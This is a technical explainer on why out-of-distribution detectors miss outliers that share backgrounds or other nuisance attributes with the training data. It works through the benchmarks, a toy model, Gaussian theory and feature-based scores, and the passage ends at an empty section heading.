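# Out-of-distribution detection failures when outliers share nuisance attributes with the training data

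## What a shared-nuisance outlier is and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model learned in training. For example, an image classifier trained only to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds will assign a photograph of a boat on a lake to one of those two classes. Because most of the waterbirds in its training photographs had water behind them, it may well label the boat "waterbird" with high confidence. A detector running alongside the classifier should flag the photograph. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2022) opens with this example and reports that common detectors miss outliers with familiar surroundings far more often than outliers whose surroundings are also new.

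An input from one of the training classes is *in-distribution* (ID). An *outlier* is an input whose true class is not one of them. The water behind the boat is a *nuisance*, an attribute that is visible in the input but irrelevant to the class. Since the training photographs also contain water, the boat is a *shared-nuisance outlier*.

### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, with higher values for inputs that look more like the training data. It accepts x as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and flags it otherwise. Output-based detectors compute the score from the classifier's logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. Feature-based detectors compute it from the network's internal representation of the input. For both types, researchers usually set λ so that a high share of ID inputs, typically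 95%, passes, and the remaining 5% are false alarms.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the first of the two standard metrics and needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input has a higher score than a random outlier. Suppose four birds score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and three boats score 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40. The bird has the higher score in nine of the twelve possible bird-boat pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 75%. Random scores give 50%, and a value below 50% means that outliers tend to score higher than ID inputs.

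FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold λ lets 95% of ID inputs pass. Suppose a test has 200 birds (ID) and 100 boats (outliers). If we lower λ until 190 birds pass and 60 boats pass too, FPR95 is 60%. Lower is better, and a detector with random scores would get 95%.

The two metrics can rank detectors differently, because AUROC averages over the whole ranking while FPR95 depends on where the lowest-scoring ID inputs fall. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) compared twelve detectors on photographs that contain a misleading cue without the object it usually accompanies, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. The detector with the lowest FPR95 (52.6%) ranked fifth by AUROC.

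### Class and nuisance as separate parts of an input

To say precisely what the boat shares with the training data, Ming and colleagues treat every input as the product of two parts:

x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

Here z_inv is the semantic part, the cues that make the object what it is, such as the shape of a bird's beak and claws. The nuisance part is z_e, and τ is the process that turns the two into pixels. An outlier takes its semantic part from a class outside the training set. It is a shared-nuisance outlier if its nuisance part comes from a setting that the training data contain, and a novel-nuisance outlier if the setting is new too. Their example of a novel-nuisance outlier is a cat indoors.

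Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state the same definition using sets. Let Y_tr be the set of labels and Z_tr the set of nuisance values that occur in training. An input with label y and nuisance z is an outlier if y ∉ Y_tr, and a shared-nuisance outlier if also z ∈ Z_tr.

Papers use different terms for much the same idea. Zhang and Ranganath call these outliers shared-nuisance OOD, or SN-OOD. Ming and colleagues call them "spurious OOD" and refer to invariant and environmental features. Zohrabi and colleagues use the name SP-OOD and refer to core and spurious features. The word "spurious" can mislead, since the definition requires only that the nuisance value occurred in training, not that it was correlated with any class. For example, a boat on water is a shared-nuisance outlier for a bird classifier even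 if the training set showed both kinds of bird equally often on water and on land.

Crossing seen and unseen classes with seen and unseen nuisances gives four kinds of input. The examples assume the bird classifier.

| Class | Nuisance | Example | Kind of input | A semantic detector should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | Waterbird on a lake, or in a forest | Ordinary ID input | Accept it |
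| Seen | Unseen | Waterbird in a living room | Covariate shift | Accept it |
| Unseen | Seen | Boat on a lake | Shared-nuisance outlier | Flag it |
| Unseen | Unseen | Cat in a living room | Novel-nuisance outlier | Flag it |

The last column depends only on the class, which reflects a choice about what detection is for that not everyone makes. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe the detection of new classes as the mainstream, but they also record work that flags covariate shift because it usually lowers the classifier's accuracy considerably. A user who wants a warning whenever the classifier is likely to be wrong might prefer that approach. Ahmed and Courville (2019), however, argue in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that OOD detection is well motivated only when the shift is semantic. They add that the context determines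 which factors count as semantic. In a collection of portraits, for example, gender is a nuisance when the classifier predicts hair colour but not when it predicts gender itself.

A detector that measures overall resemblance to the training data can make opposite errors on the second and third rows of the table. The waterbird in the living room looks unfamiliar but should be accepted, while the boat looks largely familiar but should be flagged. Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, addressed both errors by running detection on semantic information extracted from the training images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they report fewer false alarms and better detection of outliers with nuisances from the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect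 Them* (2021) separates semantic shift from background shift in language data, and finds that methods that model the density of the training texts respond more reliably to background shift than methods based on the classifier's confidence. That sensitivity can be a drawback in a detector that should respond only to new classes.

### Neighbouring problems

Researchers often use "near" outliers to mean inputs whose objects resemble the training classes. The standard example pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with different but related categories. A third gull species shown to a classifier of two gull species is also a near outlier in this sense. Ming and colleagues count shared-nuisance outliers as near too, but for a different reason. A boat has little in common with a duck as an object, and a picture of the boat is close to the training data only because of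 the water. The two kinds of outlier may therefore need different remedies, such as finer attention to plumage for the gull and less reliance on the water for the boat.

Some tests combine the two difficulties. Zohrabi and colleagues assembled photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, such as grass, snow and water, and held out two kinds at a time as outliers. If a detector accepts a fox as a dog on such a test, the cause may be the fox's shape, its surroundings or both.

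Covariate shift is easier to distinguish because the input belongs to a known class. The goal is to classify it correctly despite the new setting, which the literature calls OOD *generalisation*. The similar names cause some confusion, and the boundary is not always clear in practice. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier work left "semantic shift" vague and that the choice of outliers in many benchmarks is disputed as a result.

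### Why this kind of outlier might matter in practice

According to Zhang and Ranganath, shared-nuisance outliers are far from rare, because anomalies and normal inputs tend to come from the same settings once a system is in use. A manufacturer, for example, wants to find defective products on the factory floor, not working products somewhere else. They base this argument on how people deploy such systems and don't measure how often real outliers share their nuisances with the training data. The argument is convincing for a fixed camera above a conveyor belt, where the background hardly changes, but less so for a service that accepts photographs from anyone. Ming and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks use novel-nuisance outliers, so if the argument holds, good scores on those benchmarks may be a poor guide to how well a detector works in a factory.

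### How the nuisance becomes tied to the label

A *spurious correlation* is a link between nuisance and label that holds in the training data but can change elsewhere. Zhang and Ranganath define it through a family of distributions that share everything except this link:

p′(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) p′(z | y) p(y)

Members of the family differ only in p′(z | y), the frequency of each setting within a class. For example, nearly all waterbirds might be on water in one member and only half in another. The frequency of each class, p(y), and the appearance of a given class in a given setting, p(x | y, z), are the same in every member.

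The *correlation strength* ρ measures the link in the training set. For the birds,

ρ = P(water | waterbird) = P(land | landbird)

At ρ = 0.5, the background gives no information about the bird's class. At ρ = 0.9, 90% of waterbirds appear on water and 90% of landbirds appear on land. Each combination of class and nuisance is a *group*. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority groups, and the other two combinations are the minority groups.

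Ordinary training gives a classifier good reason to use the background. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct label. At ρ = 0.95, a rule that uses only the background labels 95% of the training images correctly. Relying on the background barely lowers average accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, with ERM on birds at this correlation strength. The network fitted the training set perfectly and reached 97.3% average test accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

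Minority groups also affect detection metrics. A waterbird in a forest is an ID input, so the detector should accept it. If many such birds receive low scores, the threshold that admits 95% of ID inputs has to drop, and the detector accepts more boats as well. AUROC also falls. A poor result can therefore come from high scores for outliers, low scores for unusual ID inputs, or both.

### Three recurring tests

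**Waterbirds.** Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in CUB, a bird dataset labeled by species, and pasted them onto backgrounds from Places, a scene dataset. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. The original training set has 4,795 images at ρ = 0.95, and its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. In the test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds. The dataset was made to study classification, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) is a recent example of that use.

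Ming and colleagues turned it into a detection test by generating new training sets at ρ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and using land and water scenes without birds, taken from Places, as shared-nuisance outliers. Zhang and Ranganath did the same and labelled the outlier class "no bird". For novel-nuisance outliers, Ming and colleagues used SVHN (photographed house numbers) and two sets of scene images, LSUN and iSUN.

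**CelebA** is a collection of celebrity portraits with annotated attributes. The class is hair colour and the nuisance is gender. Bald men serve as the shared-nuisance outliers because they belong to no hair-colour class but still look like the men in the training set. The papers divide hair colour differently. Ming and colleagues separate grey hair from other hair; 82.9% of their grey-haired portraits show men, and the same share of the others show women. Zhang and Ranganath separate blond from non-blond, as Sagawa and colleagues had done. The full training set contains 162,770 portraits but only 1,387 blond men, which limits how far one can vary ρ without duplicating images. Zhang and Ranganath therefore keep 5,548 training portraits, four times 1,387, at every correlation strength.

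To make Coloured MNIST, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour predicted the label better than the digit did in the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how the dataset is built. The label records whether the digit is below 5, except that a random quarter of the labels are flipped. The colour matches the final label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set.

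For detection, both papers keep only the digits 0 and 1 as ID classes and use other digits in the training colours as shared-nuisance outliers. Zhang and Ranganath retain the two colours and the label noise, so a digit agrees with its label only 75% of the time. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does at ρ = 0.9, but worse at ρ = 0.7. Ming and colleagues put the colour in the background and use four colours, two for each digit. They state the correlation per colour, so their highest setting of 0.45 means that 90% of a digit's images have one of its two usual backgrounds, which corresponds to ρ = 0.9. For novel-nuisance outliers, Ming and colleagues use textures and scenes, while Zhang and Ranganath use the digits 2 to 9 in blue, which differ from their shared-nuisance outliers only in colour.

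## How confidence scores fail when the background predicts the label

An output-based detector uses only the classifier's logits, so anything that shifts them more strongly toward one class raises the confidence score, including a background that was correlated with that class in training.

### Four scores computed from the logits

Let fₖ(x) be the logit for class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

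pₖ(x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

Zhang and Ranganath test four scores that start from these quantities.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | maxₖ pₖ(x) |
| Maximum logit | maxₖ fₖ(x) |
| Energy | log Σₖ exp fₖ(x) |
| ODIN | maxₖ pₖ(x̃), with all logits divided by T |

The energy is usually written with a minus sign, so that outliers get high values, but the table reverses the sign. ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks") changes the MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T, which flattens the probabilities when T is above 1. It also replaces the input x with x̃, a copy shifted slightly in the direction that raises the MSP.

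The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between logits, whereas the maximum logit and the energy score also depend on the logits' overall level. If a bird photograph has logits 3 and 1, the MSP is 88%, the maximum logit is 3 and the energy score is 3.13. Adding 2 to both logits would leave the MSP at 88% but raise the maximum logit to 5 and the energy score to 5.13.

With two classes, dividing the logits by the temperature T cannot change the ranking of inputs, because it shrinks the gap between the two logits by the same factor for every input. Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST all have two classes in these tests, so any difference between ODIN and MSP there must come from ODIN's perturbation of the input.

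### From a familiar background to a confident output

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) detects outliers perfectly only if every outlier gets a less confident output than every in-distribution input. In practice, it catches more outliers with novel nuisances than outliers that share nuisances with the training data. Zhang and Ranganath reason that both kinds contain unfamiliar objects, so the difference must come from how the network responds to the nuisance. The network apparently gives confident outputs for familiar backgrounds even when the object is new.

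This would happen if the logits were mainly a function of the nuisance:

f(x) ≈ g(z)

If a classifier relied mainly on the background, a duck on a lake and a boat on a lake would have almost the same logits, and no score computed from those logits could separate them. A cat in a living room could still have different logits, so the detector might flag it as an outlier.

The argument assumes that the objects in the two outlier sets are equally unlike the training classes. That is reasonable for Zhang and Ranganath's coloured digits, where the two sets differ only in colour, but less so for their Waterbirds experiment, where one set contains natural scenes and the other contains photographed house numbers.

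Some networks rely almost completely on the nuisance. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network with ERM on red and green zeros and ones. In training, colour matched the label 90% of the time and the digit matched it 75% of the time. The network reached 90% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind but only 10% when they reversed the link between colour and label, the same accuracies as a rule based on colour alone.

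Zhang and Ranganath measured something similar on test sets in which nuisance and label are unrelated. At ρ = 0.9, their ERM network was 48.89% accurate on coloured digits, about what colour alone would give. On Waterbirds at the same ρ, accuracy was 89.36%. A classifier that looked only at the background would get about 50% there, so f(x) ≈ g(z) cannot be literally true of the bird network. Yet detection on Waterbirds also gets worse as ρ rises, so partial reliance on the background must be enough to harm detection.

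### A toy classifier with two cues

The following toy model, which is only an illustration, shows how much reliance it takes. Let ℓ be the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit, and suppose that it is the sum of an object term and a background term:

ℓ = a·s + b·z

The object cue s is +1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for an object that resembles neither. The background cue z is +1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for a setting absent from the training data. The classifier predicts "waterbird" if ℓ is positive and "landbird" if it is negative.

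A binary classifier with log-odds ℓ has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 1/(1 + exp(−|ℓ|)), which rises with |ℓ|, so we can use |ℓ| as the detection score. If the two logits are ℓ/2 and −ℓ/2, the maximum logit and the energy also rise with |ℓ|, so all three scores rank inputs identically.

The weight b follows from the correlation strength. Water is ρ/(1−ρ) times as likely behind a waterbird as behind a landbird. If the two classes are equally common, and object and background are independent within each class, the background contributes

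b = ln(ρ/(1−ρ))

Suppose the object term is a = 2, so the bird alone would give its class a probability of 88%. A majority bird scores a + b because the object and background cues agree, while a minority bird scores |a − b| because they conflict. A boat on water scores b because it has only the background term.

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority bird (waterbird on water) | 2.00 | 2.85 | 4.20 |
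| Minority bird (waterbird on land) | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Shared-nuisance outlier (boat on water) | 0.00 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Novel-nuisance outlier (cat indoors) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUROC, birds against boats, balanced test set | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| FPR95, birds against boats, balanced test set | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At ρ = 0.7, the boat's score is closer to the minority birds' scores than those are to the majority birds' scores, but every bird still outscores the boat. At ρ = 0.9, the boat outscores every minority bird. Half the birds in a balanced test set belong to the minority groups, so the AUROC is 50%. Accepting 95% of the birds requires lowering the threshold to 0.20, which also accepts every boat.

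The order changes when b exceeds a/2. If b is below a, a minority bird scores a − b, which is less than b exactly when b > a/2. If b is above a, it scores b − a, which is always less than b. For a = 2, the order changes at b = 1, or ρ ≈ 0.73. In a real network, scores vary within each group, so performance would decline gradually.

Classification fails at a higher ρ than detection does. The classifier mislabels minority birds only if b exceeds a, which happens above ρ ≈ 0.88. Between 0.73 and 0.88, it labels every bird correctly but still gives boats higher scores than minority birds. High accuracy, even on the worst group, therefore does not guarantee that a confidence score will detect shared-nuisance outliers.

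The AUROC also depends on the composition of the test set. If the test set had the training proportions (ρ = 0.9), only 10% of the test birds would belong to the minority groups, and the AUROC would be 90% instead of 50% for the same classifier and the same boats.

Novel-nuisance outliers always score 0 in this model, so the detector catches all of them, but the margin shrinks as the correlation strengthens. At ρ = 0.5, every bird scores 2.00 higher than the indoor cat, but at ρ = 0.9 the minority birds score only 0.20 higher. With some random variation in the scores, a strong correlation would also make the detector miss novel-nuisance outliers.

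Zhang and Ranganath's coloured digits nearly satisfy the toy model's assumptions. The digit matches the label only 75% of the time, so the ideal object weight is a = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The background weight b is 0.85 at ρ = 0.7 and 2.20 at ρ = 0.9. On a balanced test set, the toy classifier's predictions would match the digit at ρ = 0.7, giving 75% accuracy, and the colour at ρ = 0.9, giving 50%. The measured accuracies in the two settings are 69.66% and 48.89%.

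The toy model's AUROC for these digits would be 50% at both correlation strengths, since 0.85 and 2.20 are both more than half of 1.10. Across their three datasets, Zhang and Ranganath found that output-based detection of shared-nuisance outliers got worse as ρ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and was sometimes at or below chance. On a balanced test set, the toy model's AUROC cannot fall below 50%, because majority inputs always score higher than outliers. A real network's AUROC can fall below 50% if the unfamiliar object adds confidence, which the toy model rules out by setting s = 0.

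### Confident outliers in a Gaussian model

Ming and colleagues prove in a mathematical model that a classifier can still rely on the nuisance even if it uses only cues that work equally well in every training environment. They also prove that some outliers will then receive confident outputs.

The label y is +1 or −1, and η is the probability that y = +1. The semantic part z_inv and the nuisance part z_e follow normal distributions whose means depend on the label:

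z_inv ~ N(y·μ_inv, σ_inv² I)

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I)

Here I is the identity matrix, so the components of each part vary independently. The semantic mean μ_inv and variance σ_inv² are the same in every environment, but the nuisance mean μ_e and variance σ_e² differ. For example, an environment might be a collection of photographs from one region, with its own link between scenery and birds.

Their Lemma 1 gives the best linear classifier within one environment. If a single feature has mean +μ in one class, −μ in the other and variance σ² in both, its best weight is 2μ/σ². A feature gets more weight when the class means are far apart relative to the noise, so the nuisance gets some weight whenever its mean differs between the classes. A classifier that used only the semantic part would have the weight vector 2μ_inv/σ_inv².

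One might try to force the classifier towards that ideal by requiring its weights to be optimal in all environments at once. Since the nuisance means and variances change from one environment to the next, the weight on the nuisance should have to be zero. **Lemma 2** shows that this reasoning can fail. Suppose there are E environments and the nuisance has d_e dimensions. If E ≤ d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, there is a direction p of length 1 and a positive number β such that

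pᵀμ_e / σ_e² = β in every environment

Finding p means solving E linear equations in d_e unknowns, and linear independence ensures that a solution exists. The projection pᵀz_e, a single number that summarises the nuisance, then has the same best weight, 2β, in every environment. A classifier that uses this projection alongside the semantic part meets the invariance requirement. It also has a lower expected loss than the classifier that uses the semantic part alone, so training favours it.

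In an example with made-up numbers, the nuisance has two dimensions, the blueness of the scene and the sharpness of the horizon, each with variance 1. Only blueness predicts the class in the first region, where μ₁ = (1, 0), and only horizon sharpness predicts it in the second, where μ₂ = (0, 2). The direction p = (0.89, 0.45) gives pᵀμ = 0.89 in both regions, so this combination of the cues is equally useful in both, although each cue alone is useful in only one.

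Photograph datasets easily meet the condition E ≤ d_e, since backgrounds can vary in many ways and most datasets cover few environments. Ming and colleagues note that data with diverse environments are often very expensive to obtain.

**Theorem 1** applies the classifier from Lemma 2 to an outlier. Let z_out be the outlier's semantic part, and assume that it is orthogonal to μ_inv, so that the object is no evidence for either class. As Ming and colleagues show in the proof, the semantic terms then cancel, which leaves

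P(y = 1 | outlier) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[2β·pᵀz_e + ln(η/(1−η))]))

Apart from the constant term for the class frequencies, this depends only on the projected nuisance. For any confidence c strictly between 0 and 1, solving the equation gives the nuisance that produces it:

pᵀz_e = (1/(2β)) · ln[c(1−η) / (η(1−c))]

With β = 1 and equally common classes, a projected nuisance of 1.10 produces 90% confidence, and 2.30 produces 99%. An ideal classifier that ignored the nuisance would produce 50% confidence in both cases.

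### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 proves that highly confident outliers exist, but it does not establish how common they are. A normal distribution assigns nonzero probability to every range of values, so backgrounds with a projected nuisance above 2.30 are always possible. Their frequency depends on parameters that the theorem does not restrict.

In the same model, the projected nuisance for the class y = +1 has mean βσ_e² and standard deviation σ_e. With β still equal to 1, an outlier whose projected nuisance exceeds 2.30 gets at least 99% confidence. If outliers have the same backgrounds as the y = +1 class, this happens to about 10% of them when σ_e = 1 but only about one in 50,000 when σ_e = 0.5, even though the theorem holds in both cases.

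Detection also depends on the model's confidence on ID inputs, which the theorem does not compare with its confidence on outliers. Let β, σ_e and σ_inv all be 1, and let the semantic part of each outlier contribute nothing. The AUROC of the MSP is then about 95% if the semantic mean μ_inv has length 2, but only about 72% if it has length 1. The nuisance has the same influence in both cases, but a stronger object cue raises confidence on ID inputs further above confidence on outliers.

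Lemma 2 is also an existence result. It shows that a classifier can satisfy the invariance requirement while using the nuisance, but not that a neural network would learn such a classifier. A further lemma, which Ming and colleagues take from earlier work, covers a more extreme case, in which the shortcut separates the classes more cleanly than the semantic part does in every environment. If the classes are equally common, a classifier that uses only the nuisance then has a lower expected loss than the ideal semantic classifier. The coloured digits at ρ = 0.9 resemble this case, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does. The theory makes the failure plausible, but experiments are needed to measure its size. In Ming and colleagues' experiments, invariance training brought little improvement.

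### How much correlation matters in practice

Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with ERM and used the energy score to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They started from a pretrained network for Waterbirds and CelebA, and trained from scratch for coloured MNIST. They trained each network for 30 epochs and ran every setting four times.

The table gives means ± standard deviations over the four runs. The last column averages the results for the three sets of novel-nuisance outliers. For coloured MNIST, ρ is the correlation strength.

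| Dataset | ρ | FPR95, shared-nuisance | AUROC, shared-nuisance | FPR95, novel-nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 59.89 ± 12.40 | 88.54 ± 4.81 | 19.20 |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 80.98 ± 4.45 | 37.35 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 74.39 ± 12.50 | 79.81 ± 8.43 | 51.32 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 70.18 ± 1.76 | 83.30 ± 0.68 | 12.05 |
| CelebA | about 0.8 | 71.28 ± 4.12 | 82.04 ± 2.64 | 13.94 |
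| Coloured MNIST | 0.5 | 5.40 ± 1.81 | 98.25 ± 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.7 | 13.5 ± 1.90 | 94.91 ± 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.9 | 30.45 ± 10.42 | 86.74 ± 7.76 | 7.65 |

In every row, the detector misses far more shared-nuisance outliers than novel-nuisance outliers. The gap is largest on CelebA, where the detector accepts about 70% of the bald men as ID but fewer than 15% of the unrelated images. The same ordering holds for all five detection scores that Ming and colleagues compared.

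The effect of correlation strength is clearest for the coloured digits. FPR95 more than doubles between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7, a difference much larger than the spread between runs, and more than doubles again at ρ = 0.9, while accuracy on the ID digits stays between 99.97% and 99.99%. Someone who monitored only the classifier's accuracy would not see that detection had become worse, much as in the toy model between ρ = 0.73 and ρ = 0.88.

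The FPR95 results on Waterbirds are weaker evidence than Ming and colleagues imply when they describe detection as "severely worsened" by correlation. FPR95 rises by 14 points between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7 and hardly at all after that. With four runs per setting, the rise is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The fall in AUROC over the same step is somewhat stronger evidence, at about 2.3 times its standard error. Each correlation strength also required a newly generated set of images, and Zhang and Ranganath later found that the random seed used to generate Waterbirds can change the results considerably.

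The CelebA results add little on this point because FPR95 differs by only about one percentage point between the two correlation strengths, which is well within the spread. Ming and colleagues did not test correlations below 0.7 because the training set would have become too small.

In the novel-nuisance column for Waterbirds, FPR95 rises by 32 points between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, even though the backgrounds are unfamiliar. This is more than twice the rise for shared-nuisance outliers. In the toy model, minority birds score lower as the correlation strengthens, which lowers the threshold for all outliers, whether or not their backgrounds are familiar. This may explain the rise, but Ming and colleagues do not report scores by group, so their results cannot confirm it.

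Among the novel-nuisance outliers, the iSUN scenes are harder to detect than the SVHN house numbers. At ρ = 0.7, FPR95 is 43.22% for iSUN and 25.53% for SVHN. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to the scenes being more similar to the training images. In terms of the toy example, the background cue of such a scene may not be exactly 0. If so, novelty is a matter of degree, although the definition treats it as a yes-or-no property.

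### Which class the outliers receive

To check that the background was responsible, Ming and colleagues examined how the classifier labelled shared-nuisance outliers. On average, it labelled 93.9% of water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of land scenes as landbirds. On CelebA, it labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired, the hair colour that was associated with men in the training data.

The Waterbirds figures are good evidence that the background influences the output, but they do not measure the model's confidence. Detection depends on how far the background shifts the logits, and the predicted labels show only the direction of that shift. In the toy model, any positive b puts every boat on water in the waterbird class. At ρ = 0.51, all of them would get that label with only 51% confidence, and the detector would catch every one.

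Cues other than gender, the nuisance the test was designed to vary, could also explain the CelebA figure. Baldness and grey hair both become more common with age, so the classifier may group bald men with grey-haired people because both look older. It could also respond to the lack of dark or blond hair.

### Missed outliers without any correlation

The toy model predicts perfect detection at ρ = 0.5, but on Waterbirds the energy score misses 59.89% of shared-nuisance outliers at this setting. If that rate is the baseline, correlation can account for only about a fifth of the misses at ρ = 0.9. On the coloured digits, the share of outliers missed rises from 5.40% at ρ = 0.5 to 30.45% at ρ = 0.9, so by the same calculation correlation can account for more than four-fifths of the misses.

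The high baseline is especially striking because the Waterbirds outliers are empty scenes, with no foreground object that could be mistaken for a bird. If any images have an object cue of 0, these should. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) still uses outliers of this kind.

One plausible reason these outliers are so hard to detect is that the network may respond to parts of an empty scene, such as branches or reeds, as if they were features of a bird. Training only requires it to separate two kinds of bird, not to give a neutral output when there is no bird. In the toy model, the object cue s would then differ from 0, and an outlier could score highly even with b = 0. Theorem 1 rules this out by assuming that the outlier's semantic part is not evidence for either class.

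The other possible reason is that the classifier gives some birds low scores. At ρ = 0.5, the bird classifier is 96.93% accurate on ID inputs, against 99.98% for the digit classifier. The low-scoring birds may include the 3% that it gets wrong and others that it barely gets right, and the threshold would have to be low enough to accept most of them. This could explain why most empty scenes pass at the threshold that accepts 95% of the birds, even though birds usually outscore empty scenes (the AUROC is 88.54%). Ming and colleagues did not test either explanation, and both could be true.

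The baseline gives a rough idea of how much a remedy could achieve by breaking only the link between background and label. If such a remedy made a network trained at ρ = 0.9 behave like one trained at ρ = 0.5, FPR95 would fall from about 30% to 5% on the coloured digits, but only from about 74% to 60% on Waterbirds.

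## How feature distances fail when representations encode the background

A two-class network reduces everything it has computed about an image to two logits, which can discard evidence that the object is unfamiliar. Feature-based detectors use the output of an earlier layer, usually the penultimate one, which comes just before the logits. This output is the *representation* r(x) of an input x, and in a ResNet-18 it consists of 512 numbers. The detector flags x if r(x) is too unlike the representations of the training data.

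### Three feature-based scores

The *Mahalanobis score*, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures the distance to the nearest class. The detector first computes the mean representation μₖ of each class k. It then computes a single covariance matrix C for all classes, which records how widely the N training examples scatter around their own class means:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (r(xᵢ) − μ(yᵢ)) (r(xᵢ) − μ(yᵢ))ᵀ

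Here μ(yᵢ) is the mean of the class that example i belongs to. The squared distance from a new input to class k, and the resulting score, are

Mₖ(x) = (r(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r(x) − μₖ)

S(x) = −minₖ Mₖ(x)

The inverse covariance C⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions that usually vary more. For example, if a feature has variance 4 within the classes, a deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance. The same deviation in an independent feature with variance 1 adds 4.

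The score is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution to each class, with a shared covariance, and taking the highest class density. Real features fit this model only loosely. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, link the score's uneven performance across networks to large differences in feature vector length, which violate the normality assumption. Rescaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved detection in their tests on 44 networks.

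A *nearest-neighbour score* makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It is the negative distance from r(x) to the closest training representation, or to the m-th closest for some small m:

S(x) = −‖r(x) − r₍ₘ₎‖

An input's nearest neighbours can match its background instead of its object. If the representation describes scenery in detail, the training images closest to a boat on a lake may be ducks on lakes.

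The *Gram-matrix score* is based on how features occur together. Each layer of the network produces feature maps, which record how strongly each feature responds at each position in the image. Multiplying these maps in pairs and summing over positions gives the layer's Gram matrix, in which an entry is large if two features respond strongly in the same places. The detector stores the smallest and largest value of each entry among the training images of each class. For a new image, it adds up how far the entries fall outside the ranges for the predicted class. A larger total means a lower score.

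### Background information in the features

According to Zhang and Ranganath, feature distances fail because the representation encodes the nuisance as well as the object. If it contained no information about the nuisance, detection should work equally well for shared-nuisance and novel-nuisance outliers whose objects are equally unfamiliar. Detection is worse for shared-nuisance outliers, so the representation must contain nuisance information.

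Representations can encode the background even when it is uncorrelated with the label. Ordinary training penalises poor predictions but does little to remove background information that the last layer can ignore. A bird classifier's logits could therefore be unaffected by the background while its penultimate layer still encodes the water behind the bird in detail.

To measure how much nuisance information the features contain, Zhang and Ranganath trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees to predict the nuisance from the representations of ERM-trained networks. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions, where 50% would mean the trees found no usable information about the nuisance.

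| Dataset | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 99.86% | 99.95% |
| Waterbirds | 92.10% | 93.49% |
| CelebA | 85.15% | 87.53% |

The nuisance is easy to recover at both correlation strengths, and about equally so. The results at ρ = 0.7 are clearer evidence that the representation encodes it, because knowing only the class would give an AUROC of at most 70% there, compared with up to 90% at ρ = 0.9.

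Zhang and Ranganath also give an argument from entropy, a measure of how many bits it takes on average to specify a value. Let r(x) be a discrete representation that is independent of the nuisance z, and let r′(x) be the same representation with some nuisance information g(z) added. Then

H(r′(x)) = H(r(x)) + H(g(z) | r(x)) > H(r(x))

Suppose r(x) has four equally likely values (2 bits), and the network also encodes which of eight equally likely backgrounds is present (3 more bits). The detector must then estimate the frequencies of 32 combinations instead of 4 values. With 3,200 training images, it has about 100 examples of each combination instead of 800 of each value, so its estimates are less accurate.

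Nuisance information raises entropy, which makes the ID distribution harder to learn. However, entropy alone does not determine how hard detection is. A more detailed description of the object also raises entropy, but it may make outliers easier to recognise. Nuisance information gives the model more to learn without helping it separate a boat on a lake from a duck on a lake.

### When an exact density is not enough

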